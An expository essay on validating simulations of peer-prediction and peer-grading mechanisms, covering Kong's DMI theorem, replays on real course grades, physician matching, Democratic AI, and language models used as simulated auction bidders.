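*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) requires at least twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, which means 22 shared essays for eleven grades. Even 22 would not be enough in practice, because with eleven essays per block, the determinant is zero unless each student uses all eleven grades exactly once. If the grades were equally common and the two students always agreed, this would happen in one block about once in 7,100 attempts, and in both blocks about once in 51 million. The theorem about average payments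 would still be true, but almost every student would receive zero.

Burrell and Schoenebeck's modified class, with two grades ("below 7" and "7 or above") and four shared essays, only just meets the minimum in Kong's theorem. Payments are still rare, because a block counts only if each student grades one of its essays 7 or above and the other below 7. About 65% of essays deserve a 7 or above, so even two perfectly accurate graders would earn something in only about 21% of assignments. In the rest, DMI could not distinguish them from students who had not read the essays. This probably explains much of DMI's poor measurement integrity there.

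The modified scale also makes DMI look more robust than it is. A student who merges signals reports 7 after seeing an 8 or a 9, but all three count as "7 or above", so merging has no effect. Hedging could change the answer only for a student who saw a 6. Burrell and Schoenebeck recognised that this made the test of strategic reporting unfair and left DMI out of their main comparison.

A coarser scale can even undermine DMI's guarantee of honesty. Frongillo notes that the mechanism is generally not truthful when agents have finer impressions than they can report. When there are two possible answers and the peer is honest, a student does best by reporting "high" only after signals that make a "high" from the peer more likely than usual. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that this limits which cutoffs for reporting "high" allow honest reporting to be an equilibrium.

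Suppose unbiased graders each use a single draw and the dividing line is 5. A peer reports "5 or above" for 88% of all essays, but for only 79% of those in which the first grader saw a 5. That grader does better by falsely reporting "below 5". Setting the line at 7, the class average, largely avoided this problem in the simulation, because both figures are then about 62% and the grader has almost nothing to gain either way.

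### What theorems assume

Theorems also depend on assumptions. Kong's theorem assumes that tasks look alike beforehand, that agents' signals are sufficiently correlated, and that agents apply the same strategy to every task. It also leaves out the cost of effort. But a simulation needs far more assumptions, because it must specify particular distributions of grades, biases and errors, which the theorem does not require.

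Even a small set of assumptions can exclude common behaviour. Frongillo observes that a student who receives a batch of essays may read them all before grading any, perhaps to avoid failing everyone. This breaks the assumption that students use the same strategy for every task. Frongillo proves that if a student's peers do use the same strategy for every task, honesty is still the student's best response, even when the student could choose a strategy that considers the whole batch.

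The guarantee fails if the peers also consider the whole batch. Suppose there are two equally common grades, and both students would see the same grade on every essay. If one student always writes "high, low, high, low" without reading, an honest partner earns zero on average, but a partner who writes the same pattern earns 1 every time. If both students are honest, they each earn only 1/4 on average. Choosing the blocks at random after the students have reported would lower the average reward for the pattern to 2/3, which is still more than 1/4.

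The students would need to see the essays in the same order, or agree on an order such as alphabetical by title. This would be easy for students in the same group of four.

So the reply is correct, but theorems and simulations still differ. Kong's theorem states its assumptions in a few lines, and Frongillo could remove one and work out exactly which guarantees still held. A simulation's assumptions are scattered through its code, and some, such as the cap that eliminates a generous grader's random errors, are side effects that nobody chose. On the other hand, a real class may violate a theorem's conditions and still closely resemble a simulated class. For students who read the whole batch first, a simulation of that behavior would be more informative than Kong's theorem.

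### When failure in a simple model carries over

If a mechanism that fails in a simplified model is likely to fail in real use, as Burrell and Schoenebeck argue, then the need to specify every detail gives little reason to doubt negative results.

The inference holds only if the model is at least as easy for the mechanism as reality in every respect that affects the result. Simulated students who are honest, make independent errors and never skip an assignment make the class easier for the mechanism.

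The amount of data is an exception. Burrell and Schoenebeck say that scarce data drives many of their results and is not a concern in some other applications. In Burrell's bird data set, 39 workers each labelled all 108 photographs, so any two workers have 108 tasks in common, which is 27 times the minimum for DMI with two possible answers. Suppose a block of 54 photographs contains 20 that both workers label "yes", 20 that both label "no", and 14 on which they disagree, seven in each direction. The determinant is 20 × 20 − 7 × 7 = 351. DMI could pay only zero in the simulated class, but it would have ample data here.

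Real differences in effort may also be larger than the simulated ones. Even the most careless simulated grader takes one honest look at each essay. If an essay deserves a 7, the expected squared error is 2.1 for such a grader, if unbiased, and 14 for a real student who enters a random number from 0 to 10. A mechanism that ranks the simulated graders poorly by effort might still detect students who do not read at all, which may be all the course staff need.

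It is safer to find out why a mechanism failed and then check whether the cause is present in the intended application. DMI's zero payments follow from the rank of a matrix, so they will occur in any course with eleven grades and fewer than 22 shared essays, however the students behave. The Peer Truth Serum's problem with rare scores should recur in other courses with rare scores, but not in a labelling task where all answers are equally common. If the cause is unknown, the researcher can try to isolate it by changing one feature of the simulation at a time, such as the number of essays per student, until the mechanism works.

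## Checking simulated results against empirical data

A researcher who has found why a mechanism fails in a simulated class still needs data from real classes to check whether the same cause is present there. If the simulated results don't match the data, the program may contain a mistake, or it may correctly implement wrong assumptions.

Robert Sargent's *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2013), a standard guide, distinguishes verification from validation. *Verification* checks that the program does what the modeller intended, and *validation* checks that the model is accurate enough for its purpose. A simulated class may be accurate enough to rank two mechanisms but not to predict how many students will pass. *Calibration* means choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches observed data. A match obtained this way is weak evidence that the model is valid,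 because the researcher chose the parameters to produce it.

| Check | What the researcher compares in peer grading |
|---|---|
| Verification | The program's results with answers worked out independently |
| Input validation | Assumed scores, biases and errors with measured ones |
| Calibration | Simulated grades with recorded ones, to choose parameter values |
| Output validation | Simulated results with records not used in calibration |
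| Prediction in advance | A forecast for next term with what then happens |

Verification usually starts with cases where the answer is obvious. In Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulated class, every unbiased grader must give a 10 to an essay that deserves one, so a 9 would mean the code has a bug.

A harder test is to generate data from a known model and see whether the fitting procedure recovers the known values. Piech and colleagues did this after finding that estimating each grader's reliability barely improved the grades in their Coursera data. Even with artificial grades generated from their own model, PG1, the procedure could not estimate reliability well from so few grades per student. Modelling reliability made a notable difference only when students graded more than ten assignments. The small improvement on real data therefore doesn't show that real graders are equally reliable.

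A program can also run correctly and still differ from the model it is named after. Under PG1, the best estimate of an essay's score weights each report by the grader's reliability. Burrell and Schoenebeck use the square root of reliability instead, following earlier work on peer grading. With four typical graders, this gives the class average 15% of the weight, compared with 11% under PG1. The difference is probably harmless, but a comparison with real grades would hardly have revealed it.

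### Why different models can fit equally well

One common way to calibrate a simulation is the method of simulated moments. A moment is a summary of the data, such as an average or a variance. The researcher calculates several moments from the records, calculates the same ones from simulations with parameter values θ, and looks for the θ that minimises

$$J(\theta) = \big(m_{\text{data}} - m_{\text{sim}}(\theta)\big)^{\top}\, W\, \big(m_{\text{data}} - m_{\text{sim}}(\theta)\big)$$

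Here m_data and m_sim(θ) are the lists of empirical and simulated moments, and W is a matrix that gives more weight to moments estimated more precisely from the data.

Suppose a modeller wants to know the variance of graders' biases, B, and the variance of their random errors, N. When two students grade the same essay, both bias and random error contribute to the gap between their reports, so the average squared gap is 2B + 2N. If the same two students also grade a second essay, the average product of their gaps on the two essays is 2B, because only the biases persist from essay to essay.

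In this invented example, the average squared gap in the records is 4.0, with a standard error of 0.2, and the average product is 1.2, with a standard error of 0.4. Weighting each of these moments by 1 divided by its squared standard error gives weights of 25 and 6.25.

| Bias variance B | Error variance N | Squared gap | Product of gaps | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
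| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

A modeller who used only the squared gap could not choose between the three rows that give 4.0. The choice matters because plain MSE ranks graders by effort much better when biases are small. A modeller who also used the product of gaps would choose the last row.

Comparing more moments will not always reveal why students report as they do, because lazy students and confused students can produce the same distribution of reports. When that happens, we cannot tell them apart from any summary of the reports.

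Several agent-based models may be consistent with the same data, so a good match does not establish which process produced the data. In *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (2007), Paul Windrum, Giorgio Fagiolo and Alessio Moneta treat this as a basic difficulty for economists who use such models.

*Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (2005), by Volker Grimm and colleagues, offers a partial remedy from ecology, which is to test a model against several patterns at once, at different scales. One example is a model of beech forests built to reproduce the forest's vertical layers and its patchwork of younger and older stands. Its predictions about features the builders had not considered, such as where the oldest trees stand, also agreed with observations. A model with the wrong process can match one pattern by luck or tuning, but it is less likely to match several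 that nobody tuned it to fit.

For peer grading, the patterns to compare with real data might include how often graders agree, how a grader's errors persist, and how scores cluster at the top of the scale. A model that matched all three would deserve more trust than one that matched only the average grade, though it might still represent graders' effort incorrectly.

*To be FAIR or RIGHT?* (Dehne, 2026) sets out a framework for judging research software that people use, such as learning technology. The framework counts a simulation study as valid if and only if the simulated data closely match the empirical data. A close match is not enough, however, because two models with different accounts of effort could both pass. Dehne describes simulation studies as rare but promising in this area, and suggests comparing an agent-based model of peer assessment with a real course. Burrell and Schoenebeck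 had already made a similar comparison in 2022.

### Structure borrowed from real courses

The weakest empirical support for a simulation is its resemblance to a model that others have tested on real data. Burrell and Schoenebeck argue that their results should apply at least to large online courses because their simulated class resembles PG1, a model that Piech and colleagues tested on Coursera grades.

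One of that test's strengths was that Piech and colleagues developed their models on one run of a human-computer interaction course and chose which to use before turning to the next run. Staff had graded three to five submissions per assignment, and each of these also had about 160 student grades. The researchers repeatedly drew four of the student grades at random, estimated the submission's score from them, and measured the error. In the second run, PG1 had a typical error of 4.81 percentage points, compared with 6.43 for Coursera's method, which took the median of the four grades.

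Part of the improvement may come from replacing a median. If errors are normally distributed, the median of four grades has a typical error about 9% larger than that of their mean, so switching to the mean would reduce error even without a model of the graders.

The choice of "true" grade matters more. Piech and colleagues used the average of all the student grades for a submission rather than the staff's grade, because they thought the two differed mostly where the marking instructions were ambiguous. Coursera's median was within ten percentage points of that average 88% of the time in the second run. Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues (2013) studied two runs of what appears to be the same course but used staff grades, and found that only 65.5% of students' grades in the second run came within 10%. The calculations differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that students share errors or standards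 that can't be detected by comparing grades with the students' own average. Missing them would therefore not have counted against PG1 in the test on Coursera data.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found two effects that the simulated class leaves out. Students rated work from their own country 3.6% higher than work from elsewhere, so a grader's bias can depend on whose work it is. Telling students about their bias also made their later grades more accurate, whereas the simulated graders keep the same bias all term.

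PG1-style models have also failed on real data. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* reports on grades from 219 students at the University of Hamburg, who worked in groups on 19 exercises. Each submission received about six peer grades and a grade from one of six teaching assistants. On artificial data, a model that estimated each grader's bias and reliability did as well with four grades per submission as the plain average did with nine. On the real data, it did no better than the plain average when both were compared with the teaching assistants' grades.

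The Hamburg researchers used more artificial data to look for an explanation. They added random noise to the true grades to imitate inconsistent teaching assistants, and the model still beat the average. It also did so when scores were skewed and 20 of 100 graders gave random marks. They concluded that a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the data was probably not the main problem.

But none of these artificial classes contained the error they describe in the real one. There, the teaching assistant gave some wrong solutions a zero while most students gave them high marks, because many students had missed the same mistake. Suppose five students give such a solution 10 and a sixth, who spots the mistake, gives it 0. The average is about 8.3. A model that estimates students' reliability may treat the sixth student as unreliable and move the estimate further from zero. So the mismatch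 could still be the problem, in a form they did not simulate.

The Hamburg course suggests that a model may not represent every course. Shared mistakes are likely when an answer can be plainly wrong, as in a proof, and perhaps less likely in the design tasks that the Coursera students graded. However, the result is about grades for submissions and does not show how well a mechanism would rank the graders.

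### Replaying mechanisms on recorded grades

A replay applies a mechanism to reports that real students have already submitted. This removes the need to invent the students' biases, errors and habits, because the reports contain their effects.

Shnayder and Parkes ran several mechanisms on the three million edX assessments. Correlated agreement, which Φ-divergence pairing reproduces when it uses total variation distance, had the least variable rewards. Shnayder and Parkes were more worried about incentives, because students disagreed with each other so often that the gain from making an effort was relatively low under every mechanism.

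Suppose a task has two equally common answers and a grader's accuracy rises from 50%, which is guessing, to 90%. If the peer is right 90% of the time, the chance that the two agree rises from 50% to 82%. If the peer is right only 60% of the time, it rises to 58%, so the grader gets a quarter of the gain for the same extra work. Peer prediction alone is therefore less likely to improve grading in a course where graders start out careless.

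Burrell and Schoenebeck ran their mechanisms on grades from four semesters of an undergraduate algorithms course at Northwestern University. They converted all grades to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and dropped some that the mechanisms could not use. The table compares the remaining grades with those from a simulated class that completes ten assignments.

| Class | Students | Peer grades | Grades per submission | Mean true grade | Variance of true grades |
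|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 94 | 4,080 | 5.4 | 8.71 | 3.80 |
| Fall 2017 | 86 | 3,102 | 5.4 | 7.57 | 4.97 |
| Spring 2019 | 49 | 1,586 | 5.1 | 7.68 | 3.69 |
| Fall 2019 | 65 | 2,089 | 5.4 | 8.25 | 2.86 |
| Simulated | 500 | 20,000 | 4 | 7 | 2.10 |

The last two columns show that the simulated scores are lower and much less spread out than the real ones, so the model's inputs match the data poorly. This affects how much students gain from hedging, which means moving their reports halfway towards the class average. For a simulated grader who takes one draw per essay, hedging cuts the average squared error before rounding from 1.89 to about 1.00. If the true scores varied as much as in Fall 2017, and the grader's errors stayed the same, hedging would cut it only to about 1.7. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the benefit of hedging in a course like this one.

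The students had graded different numbers of submissions, so Burrell and Schoenebeck compared each student's average reward with their average squared error. To avoid judging students on a handful of grades, they divided each semester into four blocks of assignments and kept only students with grades in every block. That left 42 to 84 students per semester.

The five mechanisms with the highest average Kendall's tau over all four semesters were, in order, model-based MSE, plain MSE, the KL version of model-based pairing, output agreement, and the H² version of model-based pairing. The same five had led in simulation, in a slightly different order. The last three were too close on the real data to rank reliably.

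The same five of the twelve mechanisms lead both the simulated and real-data rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, the probability of this would be 1 in 792. That figure overstates the evidence because the mechanisms are related. For example, plain and model-based MSE use nearly the same formula, so they tend to do well or badly together. Still, the agreement is hard to attribute to chance alone.

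The mechanisms did worse in absolute terms on real classes than on simulated ones. Burrell and Schoenebeck plot average AUCs on a scale from about 0.65 to 0.95 for the simulated classes and from about 0.45 to 0.80 for the real ones. Random rewards would achieve an AUC of 0.5. An instructor who adopted the best mechanism based on the simulation would probably find that it separates good graders from bad ones less well than expected.

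The real results are also much noisier than the simulated ones. For unrelated rankings of 42 students, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and for 84 students it is about 0.07. The simulated results are averages over 50 classes of 500 students, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.004. Data from four semesters can roughly separate better mechanisms from worse ones, but can't rank them in detail.

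### Grades that depend on the graders

In the replay, Burrell and Schoenebeck judged some of the students' reports against grades that those reports had helped to determine, a weakness that more semesters of data would not fix. They treated each submission's final grade as its true grade. Instructors assigned some of these grades, and the rest came from Vancouver, an algorithm that combines instructors' grades with peer grades and takes account of how accurate each peer grader seems to be.

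Treating averaged peer grades as the true grades could favour mechanisms that reward closeness to the consensus. If an essay deserves a 6 and four students give it 8, 8, 8 and 6, the fourth student is the most accurate, and an instructor's grade would show this. If the recorded grade is instead the average of the peer grades, it is 7.5, which rounds to 8, and the fourth student appears the least accurate. Plain MSE penalises the first three students by 0.25 each and the fourth by 2.25. This favours the wrong students, but it would count as a success when checked against the recorded grade.

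In the extreme case where every true grade was the unrounded average of the peer grades, each student's squared error would equal their penalty under plain MSE, so the mechanism would appear perfect no matter how badly the class graded.

Burrell and Schoenebeck defend the grades as unbiased estimates of the truth, since the course considered them fair enough to give to real students. This does not answer the objection, because grades can be right on average and still err in the same direction as the consensus on each essay, which is enough to make plain MSE look better than it is. Burrell and Schoenebeck add that converting the grades to an eleven-point scale makes the results less sensitive to how the course produced them. The conversion helps with small errors but not with an essay that most of the class misjudged.

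The objection applies most strongly to the high rankings of plain and model-based MSE. It explains less well why model-based pairing beat the published version of Φ-divergence pairing, since both reward correlation between peers. A cleaner test would use only submissions that instructors had graded without seeing the peer grades, though this would leave less data.

The replay also cannot test how well mechanisms reward effort, because nobody recorded how hard the Northwestern students tried. It supports the simulated results about squared error but provides little evidence about the results that measured quality by effort.

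### Deviations from real reports

Burrell and Schoenebeck also repeated their test of strategic reporting. For each semester and mechanism, they took one student at a time, rewrote that student's real reports according to a strategy such as hedging or always writing 10, and recorded the change in the student's rank. They left out the strategy of correcting one's own bias, because real students' biases are unknown.

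All versions of model-based pairing, and the Peer Truth Serum, resisted manipulation in many or all combinations of semester and strategy. The total variation version of Φ-divergence pairing also resisted it to some extent. The other mechanisms, including plain MSE, model-based MSE and output agreement, were consistently open to some form of manipulation. These results agree with the simulations, but always writing 10 helped students less than it did in some simulated classes, because no real class consisted mostly of students who did so.

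These results are probably the more trustworthy of the Northwestern findings, because the problem with the true grades mostly doesn't affect them. The test compares a student's rank before and after the change, and both ranks come from rewards that the mechanism calculates from reports. The true grades affect the comparison only through the class average and variance, which some of the strategies and mechanisms use.

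A test that simulates hedging by altering real reports assumes that the original reports were honest, which they may not have been. Suppose the class average is 8 and a student whose honest grade would be 4 has already hedged by reporting 6. The test treats 6 as the honest report and changes it to 7. Even if the change from 6 to 7 gains the student nothing, the mechanism may still have rewarded the change from 4 to 6.

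The recorded students graded under whatever rules their course had at the time, rather than under the mechanisms the researchers were testing. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships observed under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adjust to the change.

### Imitating lower effort

Researchers can approximate the effect of effort more closely by degrading real reports, and Xu and colleagues describe a way to do this without knowing the correct answers. The researcher picks an agent at random, replaces some of the agent's reports with random ones, and recalculates the agent's score. The average fall in score over many repetitions is Δμ. Dividing Δμ by σ, the standard deviation of the agents' original scores, gives a number proportional to the mechanism's sensitivity to effort.

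Under their model of effort, in which the error table Γ(e) is a mixture of full effort and uniform guessing (Γ_shirk), this imitation is exact. Replacing each report at random with probability δ gives

$$(1-\delta)\,\Gamma(e) + \delta\,\Gamma_{\text{shirk}} = \Gamma\big((1-\delta)e\big)$$

Replacing a tenth of the reports of an agent with effort 0.8 therefore gives the reports of an agent with effort 0.72.

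Suppose this lowers the average score by 1.5 points under one mechanism, where scores have a standard deviation of 3, and by 0.9 points under another, where the standard deviation is 1.2. The drops are 0.5 and 0.75 standard deviations. Scores under the second mechanism respond more clearly to effort, even though they fall by fewer points.

Xu and colleagues designed the method for real records but tested it on simulated ones. In each test, the method had only one data set and no correct answers, as it would in a real course. Mechanisms with higher ratios needed smaller payments to sustain the same effort, so the method recovered the ranking that matters to a designer.

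The calculation treats the agents as alike and attributes differences in their scores to chance. Both assumptions would be doubtful for real reports, because real student graders also differ in ability and bias. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of 3 and lasting differences between students independently contribute a standard deviation of 4, the combined standard deviation is 5, and the first mechanism's ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The second mechanism's ratio might fall by a different amount, which could change the ranking.

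The other assumption is that lower effort looks like random answers. This is probably true of someone clicking through a survey, but a student who skims an essay and grades its spelling is not answering at random. To imitate this student, a researcher would have to replace some real grades with grades based on spelling, which is possible if the essays are available. The method also cannot show how a careless student would have graded with more care, because it can only simulate lower effort.

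### Doctors' preferences and simulated markets

Some replays avoid most of these problems because the mechanism works with preferences that people can state directly. In the United States, new doctors and hospital training programmes rank each other, and a central clearinghouse uses the rankings to fill the positions. It aims for a *stable* matching, in which no doctor and programme would both prefer each other to what they got.

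There can be more than one stable matching. Suppose doctor A prefers programme X and doctor B prefers programme Y, while X prefers B and Y prefers A. Both doctors get their first choice if the doctors make the offers, and both programmes get theirs if the programmes make them. Both matchings are stable because no doctor and programme would both prefer each other to their assigned match.

In the 1990s, the clearinghouse for American doctors filled about 20,000 positions a year, and critics worried that its algorithm favoured hospitals. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson designed a replacement based on offers from applicants, which they describe in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999). They ran both designs on the preference lists that doctors and programmes had submitted in several earlier years. Only about one applicant in a thousand would have received a different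 position under the new design.

Existing theory did not predict such a small difference, and doctors might have been strategic in the lists they submitted under the old rules. Roth and Peranson therefore also simulated markets in which they knew everyone's preferences. When each applicant ranked only a few programmes in a large market, few applicants had more than one possible stable match, but most did when everybody ranked everybody. Real applicants' lists are short because they interview at only a small fraction of programmes.

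The two-doctor example works the same way. If A interviewed only at X and ranks only X, Y cannot hire A. Y hires B, who prefers Y, and X hires A. The result is the same whoever makes the offers.

In 2005, Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian proved a version of this result for large markets with short lists and one position per employer, and in 2009 Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak extended it to employers with several positions. In 2017, Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno showed that long lists matter less than the original simulations suggested. The simulations had equal numbers on each side, which, as with the random traders, produced an unrepresentative result. Adding even one person to one side removes most of the alternative stable matchings.

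This case is more convincing than the peer-grading replays because the real lists and the simulations complement each other. The real lists showed that the effect was small in the actual market. The simulations showed why, and suggested that few applicants could gain by misstating their preferences under either design. If so, doctors had little reason to change their lists when the rules changed. The main worry about a replay is that people would act differently under the new rules, and this worry remains for peer grading because a new payment rule is meant to change how students grade.

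### Trying a simulated design on new people

The most demanding test is to choose a mechanism using simulated people and then see how real people respond to it. Raphael Koster and colleagues did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players with unequal amounts of money chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a mechanism divided the proceeds among the players.

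Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule for dividing the money, one that the simulated players would vote for. The resulting rule took account of how much people contributed relative to what they had. When new groups of people played under this rule and under conventional alternatives, such as equal shares, a majority voted for the learned rule.

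The vote was a test that the simulation could have failed, because the search could easily have found a rule that exploited some quirk of the neural networks and that real players had no reason to like. Success in the vote shows that the networks imitated people accurately enough to find a rule that people preferred in this game, but not that they were accurate in every respect.

A follow-up by Koster and many of the same colleagues, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), applied the approach to a harder situation. A mechanism repeatedly handed out shares of a common resource, and players decided how much to give back. If they gave back too little, the resource ran out. The researchers again trained simulated players on human behaviour and then trained a mechanism on the simulated players. With real people, the trained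 mechanism produced a larger total gain than the standard rules they compared it with. It was more generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who had not reciprocated.

The researchers then studied what the trained mechanism did and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The rule performed about as well and was more popular. That matters for peer prediction, where a sound formula may still confuse the people it is supposed to motivate.

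This approach would be harder to apply to peer grading. In both games, the researchers could see every contribution, so they could fit the simulated players to the behaviour that the mechanism was meant to change. In a course, instructors can see students' reports but not their effort. Simulated graders that match past reports perfectly may still respond wrongly to a new payment rule, because lazy students and confused ones can submit the same reports.

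Instructors could still test a prediction by simulating two payment rules, recording which one should produce more accurate grades, and assigning students to the rules at random. They would then grade a random sample of submissions without seeing the peer grades, so that the students' reports could not influence the reference grades.

The sample would need to be fairly large. Suppose instructors regrade 60 essays under each rule, each essay has four peer grades, and the graders' errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1.9. The difference in average squared error between the rules then has a standard error of about 0.25. One rule would have to reduce squared error by about a quarter for the difference to reach two standard errors. If students share mistakes, as they did in Hamburg, the four grades on an essay carry less information, so instructors would have to regrade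 more essays.

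## Language models as simulated participants

The simulated players in the Democratic AI experiments learned from records of people playing the same game. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, can play without them. The researcher describes the rules in plain English, gives the model a goal and some private information, and asks for its move. The model can respond to rules that nobody has tried, and it can read an essay, which none of the simulated graders so far could do.

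Language models could fill a gap in simulated peer grading. Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulated graders could not judge an essay by its spelling, because the simulation did not include any essay text. A language model that grades real essays might use that shortcut, or one that the researcher had not thought of. But real essays do not come with true scores, and knowing those scores is the main advantage of a simulated class. One compromise is to plant flaws in the essays, so that the researcher knows at least part of what score each one deserves.

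With a language model, the researcher also no longer writes the decision rule. The code for a hedging grader shows that it moves its report halfway to 7, but with a language model the researcher sees only the prompt and the answer. Li and Tao (2026) point out in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. An agent that gives a 6 to an essay worth a 4 may have hedged, been lenient or missed a mistake, and its explanation may not show which.

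### Effort as an instruction

In Burrell and Schoenebeck's program, raising the effort parameter λ makes a grader's signals more accurate by an amount the researcher can calculate. With a language model, the researcher can only write an instruction such as "you are in a hurry and grade carelessly". Nobody knows in advance what effect this will have, so the researcher has to measure it by having the agent grade essays with known scores under each instruction. If the error variance is 1.0 for "careful" agents and 1.1 for "careless" ones, the instruction has had little effect.

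Even a large difference may not come from the behavior being simulated. The model might read the whole essay, work out an accurate grade and then add an error to seem careless, whereas a student who skims never works out the accurate grade. Showing the model only the first paragraph would imitate skimming more directly.

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an instruction by adding one sentence to each agent's description and comparing the outcome with a matched run without it. They tested 23 such sentences in four simulated settings, including a neighbourhood that could become segregated and a group that paid for a shared good. For 12 of the 23, the 90% interval for the effect lay entirely on the predicted side of zero.

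The wording strongly affected the outcome. In the shared-good setting, different versions of a sentence about disliking inequality could move the outcome in opposite directions, even though the researchers had checked that the versions meant the same thing. Moving a sentence elsewhere in the description could also change its effect.

Running one prompt many times therefore gives false precision. Suppose the effect of an instruction varies between wordings with standard deviation τ, and single runs vary with standard deviation σ. With k wordings and n runs of each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

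$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

If τ is 10 percentage points and σ is 20, a thousand runs of one wording give a standard error of 10 points, while splitting those runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to 3.2 points.

### Bidders in seven auction formats

Auctions are well suited to comparing language models with people because theory gives an exact bid for each situation, and decades of laboratory experiments show how people depart from it. The September 2026 revision of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with five models and seven auction formats.

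In a first-price auction, the highest bidder pays their own bid, so it makes sense to bid less than the item is worth. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. An ascending clock auction follows the same logic, but the price rises step by step and bidders decide when to drop out. Some of the auctions used private values, which differ between bidders. Others used a common value, which is the same for everyone, and each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of it.

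GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash were large models that did not reason at length before answering. GPT-5-mini did reason at length, and Llama-3-8B was a small model. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model. Each bidder's prompt contained a value or an estimate and an instruction to maximise its expected profit.

The human data are partly simulated too. Published experiments report summaries instead of individual bids, so Shah and colleagues fitted a mixture of accurate, high and low bidders to each summary and generated bids from it. They then varied the mixtures while keeping them consistent with the summaries. In all 2,000 versions, people's first-price bids were further from theory than their second-price bids.

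The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. Dashes mark cases with fewer than ten usable bids.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, independent private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
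| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, related private values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, related private values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, independent private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Open clock, related private values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

The models' errors differ in size from human errors. No model fell within the plausible human range in more than two of the five private-value formats.

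The models' bidding errors also often go in the opposite direction from people's. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high. Among bids that missed the true value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two thirds of Claude's were too high. When values were related, 80% of people's errors were overbids, while most errors by all five models were underbids.

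The ranking of formats matches the human one better. Over the five private-value formats, Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the human ranking is 0.60, so eight of the ten pairs are in the same order in both. Claude and Gemini each had enough data for four formats and scored 0.67. Llama reversed the human order, with a tau of −1 over three formats. GPT-5-mini scored −0.33, but its errors were so small that their order means little. In common-value auctions, all five models did worse in the first-price format than in the second-price format, as people do.

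These correlations are computed from only five formats. Of the 120 possible orders of five formats, 14 agree with the human order at least as well as GPT-4o's does, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time. For the other two models, the figure is about 17%. Shah and colleagues report that GPT-4o's tau stayed positive in every resample of the data, but this shows only that they measured these five formats precisely, and a sixth format might not fit the pattern.

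An agent can get some of the order of difficulty right without behaving much like a person. Suppose it ignores the payment rule and always bids 90% of its value. In a second-price auction, its bid is 10% below the theoretical bid. In a first-price auction with three bidders, the theoretical bid is two thirds of the bidder's value, so the same agent bids 35% too much. It would reproduce the finding that first-price auctions are harder, but not the advantage of the clock, because it would drop out at 90% of its value and be just as far off as in a sealed auction. The clock results are therefore better evidence that a model behaves like people, but Claude and Gemini each have usable data for only one of the two clocks.

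People bid truthfully more often in a sealed second-price auction when the instructions describe it as a clock, although the rules are the same. Shah and colleagues also tested whether this description helps language models, as it should if the models find the same things hard as people do.

| Model | Average error, usual description | Average error, clock description | Bids within 2% of value, usual description | Bids within 2% of value, clock description |
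|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |

The description reduced average error for two of the three models. It increased the share of nearly truthful bids, which is closer to what improved in people, only for GPT-4o. The researchers explain Gemini's result by saying that it already bid almost truthfully and had little room to improve. That would explain a lack of change, but Gemini's average error nearly doubled.

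A test with online auctions went better. On eBay, where auctions end at a fixed time, many people bid at the last moment. Last-minute bidding was much less common in Amazon's early auctions, where a late bid extended the deadline. In the simulated versions, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, and in 2 of 30 with extensions.

### Screening mechanisms by rank

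Shah and colleagues propose using language models only to rank candidate mechanisms. A designer would run several models on each candidate, drop the candidates that do badly, and test the rest on people to measure the sizes and directions of the effects. The designer should first check that each model reproduces known human rankings, and should trust a new ranking only if the models agree on it. Running more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o cost less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar study with people.

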